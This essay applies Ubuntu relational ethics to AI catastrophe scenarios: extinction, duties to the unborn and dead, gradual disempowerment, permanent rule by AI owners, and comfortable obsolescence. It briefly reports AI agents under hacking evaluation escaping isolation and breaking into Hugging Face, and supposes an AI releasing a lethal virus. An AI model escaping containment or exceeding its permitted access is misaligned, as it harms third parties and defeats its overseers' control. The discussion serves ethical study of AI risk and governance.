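Suppose an AI agent designs and releases a virus that kills everyone within a month. The four steps apply directly, and the agent's makers have wronged 8 billion people if they should have known that it might do this. But almost any moral theory would condemn the makers for the killing, so this case gives little reason to prefer a relational one.

Moral theories disagree more about the empty world that would follow. The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the state in which nobody is left. On some views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On others, the empty world is a further loss, because it will never again contain happy lives, music or science.

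To separate the two, suppose that people come to prefer AI companions to partners and stop having children. Nobody deceives or forces them, everyone lives to old age, and the last human dies around 2160. Metz's principle seems to imply that nobody has wronged anybody, since people respected one another's capacity to the end. But the process would still damage relationships. The last few thousand people would be very old and scattered across the world, with few neighbours and nobody young enough to bury the dead. A relational account can count this as a harm even if machines keep them fed and free of pain.

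AI systems might outlive the last human being, and Metz's criterion leaves open whether some of them could be members of the community. If they were, part of the community would survive. Sauchelli similarly argues that if "us" could include some AIs, a future in which only they survived might not always count as our extinction. Even so, their survival would not excuse whoever let the virus kill 8 billion people.

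### Duties to the unborn and the dead

Many Ubuntu thinkers include the unborn and the dead in the community, so either group might have a complaint about a world without people even if no living person does.

Nyamudo argues that future people have dignity because they belong to the community, since living people create them, and because they already influence what living people do. Expectant parents, for example, choose names and set aside clothes and food. He prefers this argument to Mbiti's more mystical idea that rain links past, present and future generations, because people without religious beliefs can accept his argument too. He also quotes Kwasi Wiredu, who thought that a traditional African would be baffled by Western philosophers' debate over whether the unborn have rights.

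Nyamudo borrows an example from the philosopher Clark Wolf. Thomas lives alone on an island with a renewable source of food. He knows that other men will arrive after he dies, one after another, and that none of them can survive if he eats too much. Thomas wrongs these men if he does, but they will arrive whatever he does, whereas nobody will arrive if humanity dies out. A duty to leave food for one's grandchildren does not obviously include a duty to have grandchildren. So Nyamudo's premises seem to imply that it is wrong to leave behind AI systems that will kill or enslave people born in 2100, but they don't show that it would be wrong if nobody were born in 2100.

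The dead may have a stronger complaint, because they have already lived. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that causing human extinction would wrong our forebears, even if everyone alive agreed to it. Many of them gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. In the paper's analogy, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a dying stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what he gave.

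In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that the living betray a trust, because they never made an agreement with the dead. She thinks her neighbours would not betray her if she gave them a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they bought a new kitchen instead. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified in doing so. They add that sacrifices can be worthwhile to different degrees, so people need not identify a point at which the dead have received their due.

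This secular argument resembles one that Nyamudo takes from Kevin Behrens, who holds that gratitude to past generations is hollow unless people treat future ones equally kindly. Menkiti's beliefs about ancestors would make the injury worse. If no community survived to remember them, all ancestors would presumably join the nameless dead at once and stop being persons. Neither Menkiti nor Flikschuh applies his account to extinction, but it seems to give the dead an interest in humanity's survival, whether or not they sacrificed anything. It also requires a belief that ancestors exist, whereas Kaczmarek and Beard need only the claim that people can wrong the dead.

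A duty to keep humanity going could become oppressive if a government used it to make women have children. Kaczmarek and Beard recognise limits on what people owe to the past. People need not, for instance, make a greater sacrifice than the original benefactor accepted, and what they owe should broadly fit with their own idea of a good life. These limits would protect a woman who does not want a child. They give much less protection to a company that wants to build a dangerous system, because not building it costs the company money but doesn't interfere with anyone's body.

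### Gradual disempowerment

People might also survive but lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content. Ideas spread only through human minds, so a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear with those communities.

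AI could end this dependence without rebelling against anyone. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. As machines replace workers, wages shrink, people buy less, and producers have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers may listen less to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes, as happens in some oil-rich states. It could pay everyone an income to replace their wages, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would shift the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

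Suppose 900 bus drivers in a city go on strike over pay. Today the council has to negotiate, because many people can't get to work. If the buses drive themselves, the former drivers can still march to the town hall, but the buses will keep running. They can still vote, but the council now gets most of its revenue from the company that owns the buses and uses the company's software to draft the transport budget. None of these changes breaks a law, and each probably saves money.

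Kulveit and his co-authors treat human usefulness mainly as a source of influence. Someone who accepts Ubuntu could add that contributing is itself part of standing in community. On that view, the drivers would lose something once nobody relied on them to get to work, even if a new law gave them three seats on the council. Kulveit and his co-authors don't make this argument, and they say they aren't trying to judge whether present institutions are just.

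It is hard to say who has wronged the drivers. Metz's principle applies to what people do, and here thousands of managers and officials each do something small. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as brought about by many AI systems together, with no single agent causing a decisive event. A relational thinker might answer that the community as a whole has failed, as Flikschuh said of communities that don't make persons out of infants. That seems right, but people rarely act when everyone is blamed. The people most at fault would be those who could see the whole process and get others to slow down together, such as ministers and the heads of the largest companies.

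Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold like this. He argues that Kulveit's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the resistance that usually accompanies new technology. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. The drivers might block the depot, passengers might boycott the buses, and a party might win an election by promising to bring the drivers back. Jedlička also suggests that the greatest disruption could come from people reacting to expected AI before it arrives.

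His criticism makes the scenario less certain but does not affect whether it would be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also partly answer it by arguing that past protests worked because the authorities needed people. A state with automated police might predict unrest and stop it early. Relational harms could weaken resistance too, although neither paper puts it this way. A strike needs workers who trust each other and will share food for weeks. If AI companions and automated services have already replaced many of those ties, as Segun and Naidoo fear, people may find it harder to organise when they most need to.

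### Permanent rule by the owners

In a different catastrophe, five directors of one company own all the advanced AI systems, which obey them perfectly. The directors control the farms, the hospitals and an army of drones, and nobody can remove them from power. When they die, their chosen heirs take over. By the usual definition, this is not a loss of control, because the directors can switch off any system they like.

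The directors may be kind, providing free medicine and granting most requests. A utilitarian might approve of this world if people were healthier and happier than they are now. Under Metz's principle, the directors would still fail to respect everyone else. Identifying with other people requires cooperating with them on voluntary terms, and nobody can refuse the directors' terms. Their subjects receive benefits but cannot take part in common decisions or hold the directors accountable. Because the arrangement is permanent, the same would be true of people born centuries later.

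Nyamudo comes close to this conclusion when he argues that the future should not depend on the decisions of only "the rich and powerful". He is discussing whether a state should discourage poor families from having children, but his reason also applies to who should own AI. Everyone has an obligation to make decisions about the future, so a few people wrong the rest if they reserve those decisions for themselves.

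According to a Setswana proverb, *kgosi ke kgosi ka batho*, a chief is a chief through the people. The proverb can serve as a moral demand, but it also describes how chiefs kept their position. If a chief treated his people badly, they might move away with their cattle and leave him with nobody to lead. The five directors need no one's labour, taxes or loyalty, so they could rule without being chiefs in the proverb's sense.

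Not every version of Ubuntu condemns permanent rule so clearly. Someone who wanted to maximize harmony might welcome the directors if they prevented wars. Menkiti ties personhood to fulfilling the obligations of one's station, and the directors could assign everyone a station. A neo-republican would object to unchecked power more directly than Menkiti or someone maximizing harmony would. To condemn permanent rule, a relational account therefore needs Metz's requirement that cooperation be voluntary, or Gyekye's claim that people keep a dignity and a power of judgment that no community gave them.

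### Comfortable, but unnecessary

Suppose there are no directors either. By 2080, AI systems run the economy, and in a small town in the Free State they grow the food, teach the children and nurse the sick. Nobody is poor or in pain. Residents' average rating of their satisfaction with life has risen from 6 to 8 out of 10. Machines are better than the residents at everything the residents do.

Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy they can neither understand nor influence to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they don't understand. They use the comparison for an extreme scenario in which people may also struggle to get what they need, but it also fits a comfortable town. The town has improved if we count only satisfaction, but on a relational account its people are seriously harmed because they have almost nothing left to give each other.

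Lindiwe's father has had a stroke. She would like to wash and feed him, but the nursing machine does it more gently and never lets him choke. If she acts out of solidarity, for his sake rather than to feel useful, she should apparently leave it to the machine. The same will be true of the neighbour who offers soup and the cousin who offers to mend the roof. Everybody in the town can be as kind as before, but their kindness now gives them a reason not to help each other themselves.

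One reply is that people need more than competent service. Lindiwe's father may want her to sit with him, however clumsy she is, because she is his daughter. Retired people with good pensions often help their friends and grandchildren even though no economy depends on them. If the townspeople still want each other's company, they can show solidarity, and the harm is much smaller than it first seemed. The harm is grave only if machines also meet the need for company, so that Lindiwe's father would rather talk to his companion system than to her.

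Even then, Metz's principle may not identify a wrong, because everyone chose the machines freely and kept the capacity to relate to others. The result is easier to condemn on Menkiti's account, because children who grow up in this town will have few obligations to carry out, and so few chances to become persons. Neither philosopher discusses such a town. Metz's theory is more useful for condemning what people do to each other, and Menkiti's for describing what a community has lost when nobody has done anything very wrong.

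In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns offers a way to describe the loss without either theory. She imagines people who rely so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence and no longer create art or make discoveries. They are still alive, but many of us would hesitate to say that humanity has survived. She suggests that "humanity" may refer to human achievements, abilities and flourishing, which includes relationships. The townspeople have not lost their intelligence, so their case is somewhat different. But if relationships are part of what makes humanity worth preserving, a world of such towns would have lost some of that value even if the population stayed at 8 billion.

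It would be dangerous to conclude that people who mainly receive help are worth less. Lindiwe's father has been able to do little for anyone since his stroke, but he is still a person. Manzini's criticism of Menkiti as ableist is relevant here. The objection to the town should be that it takes away people's opportunities to give, not that those who cannot give have failed.

Some theories of welfare support the same objection. A philosopher who counts friendship and achievement as good in themselves would also say that life in the town has become worse. The relational account therefore differs most from theories that measure only pleasure or satisfied preferences.

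### Two million people or a tenth of a percentage point

A theory can condemn several evils without establishing which one a government should prevent first. Suppose a ministry can fund only one of two programmes (the figures are invented). The first would give access to bank accounts and clinic appointments to 2 million people whom automated systems now refuse because they lack identity documents. The second would fund safety research that cuts the risk of human extinction from 1.0% to 0.9%.

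*Expected value* is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 1.0% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.9% risk means 72 million, so the research saves 8 million lives in expectation. If exclusion removes 5% of the value of a person's life, ending it for 2 million people is worth as much as saving 100,000 lives. The research is then 80 times as valuable, even without counting anyone who might be born later.

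Ubuntu thinkers have not agreed on how to weigh restoring someone's standing against reducing a small chance of death. Metz requires respect for everyone's capacity to commune, but this doesn't determine how many bank accounts are worth one life. He also thinks people may give priority to those with whom they share a life. South Africa has 63 million people, so a ministry there that counted only its own citizens would compare 63,000 expected lives (0.1% of the population) with the equivalent of 100,000, and would choose to end the exclusion.

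Nyamudo's view supports emergency help for living people more than it supports neglecting to prevent future catastrophes, though it might also seem to favour the first programme. He imagines a state that has set aside gold for future generations when a storm destroys many of its citizens' houses. He thinks the state should spend the gold on shelter now, because the danger to future people is only probable and the state can save more gold later. However, extinction would also kill people alive now, and nobody could make up for it later. A state that waited for a flood to become certain would also never build a dyke. Nyamudo himself warns African governments not to put off thinking about future generations until they have solved poverty, since even the United States hasn't managed that.

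A defender of Ubuntu could reply that partiality has limits. Metz thinks it unjust for officials to favour their relatives with public money, and a similar limit may apply to governments that neglect foreigners in mortal danger. Also, if every government counts only its own citizens, they may all decline to fund research that would be worth far more to them together than it costs. People who share a danger have a common project even if they did not choose it, and a relational ethics should be good at explaining why each of them should contribute. This is a better argument for an international fund than for asking one ministry to give up its programme for excluded people.

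The other reply is that the expected-value calculation is less secure than it looks, because nobody can measure an extinction risk to a tenth of a percentage point. If the research has only a 1-in-100 chance of reducing the risk at all, it saves 80,000 expected lives, and the first programme does better even on an impartial count. This is a good reason for the ministry to ask how well the research works, but not to stop calculating, because it has to spend the money on something even if it refuses to estimate.

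Neither reply gives Ubuntu a way to decide how much of one good to give up for another. A ministry could use expected value to compare the programmes and relational principles to rule out certain ways of paying for them. For example, it could refuse to defund the excluded people's last clinic to pay for the research, just as Metz's car may not run over a pedestrian to reach the hospital.

The choice is also less stark when one project serves both aims. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. *Personal reflections on longtermism*, by a woman living and working in Africa, asks them to support a wider range of projects, without rejecting their current work. Giving excluded people more say over AI could be one such project, if their lack of influence makes a catastrophe more likely.

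### Does unequal power make loss of control more likely?

Suppose a company alone decides when to release an AI system, and it can earn an extra $100 million by releasing the system before it has finished testing it. There is a 1% chance that the system escapes and does $500 million of damage to the company and $50 billion to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $5 million, so releasing the system early makes it $95 million better off on average. Everyone else's expected loss is $500 million, so the company and everyone else together would be $405 million worse off on average.

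Economists would call the damage to others an *externality*, and they could explain it without Ubuntu. The example shows how power asymmetry can help cause loss of control as well as make it more unjust, because the people who would suffer most of the harm from an accident can't insist on more tests. Companies can also use their wealth to preserve that asymmetry. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI developers have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and they cite tobacco companies, which influenced both laws and attitudes for decades. Jedlička adds that a small number of large technology firms, with support from banks and government agencies, control the leading research.

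Yet spreading power among more developers could increase the danger. In Kulveit's account, competition drives much of the process, because firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Twenty companies racing each other might test less carefully than two. The inequality that matters for safety is between those who build AI and those who bear the risk, and creating more AI companies does little to reduce it. If Kenya's government trained its own frontier model, it would gain influence but also join the race. It could gain influence without adding a competitor if it were able to inspect foreign systems and refuse unsafe ones.

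An incident in July 2026 shows the inequality on a smaller scale. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The evaluation group METR described the agents' behaviour in a report that August. OpenAI had chosen to run the test and had decided how to isolate the agents. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion, and its users presumably bore some of the risk too, though they had no part in those decisions.

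The incident doesn't show that unequal power caused the escape. A university with no commercial ambitions could also fail to isolate its agents, and a panel of Hugging Face's users might have approved the test. But people who expect to suffer from a mistake have more reason to ask what happens if the isolation fails, and the test didn't require permission from anyone in that position.

On a relational view, repair would begin with a full and truthful account of what happened, as the Truth and Reconciliation Commission required of those who sought amnesty. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports in August. OpenAI would also have to compensate people for any losses, and its staff and directors, not the agents, would be responsible. But compensation alone would let a company treat the danger to other people as a business expense. To restore the standing of the people its tests endanger,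 the company would have to give them a real part in deciding whether and how the next test goes ahead. Although Kassa rejects even a temporary moratorium on AI, those people would have very little part in the decision if they could never stop a test.
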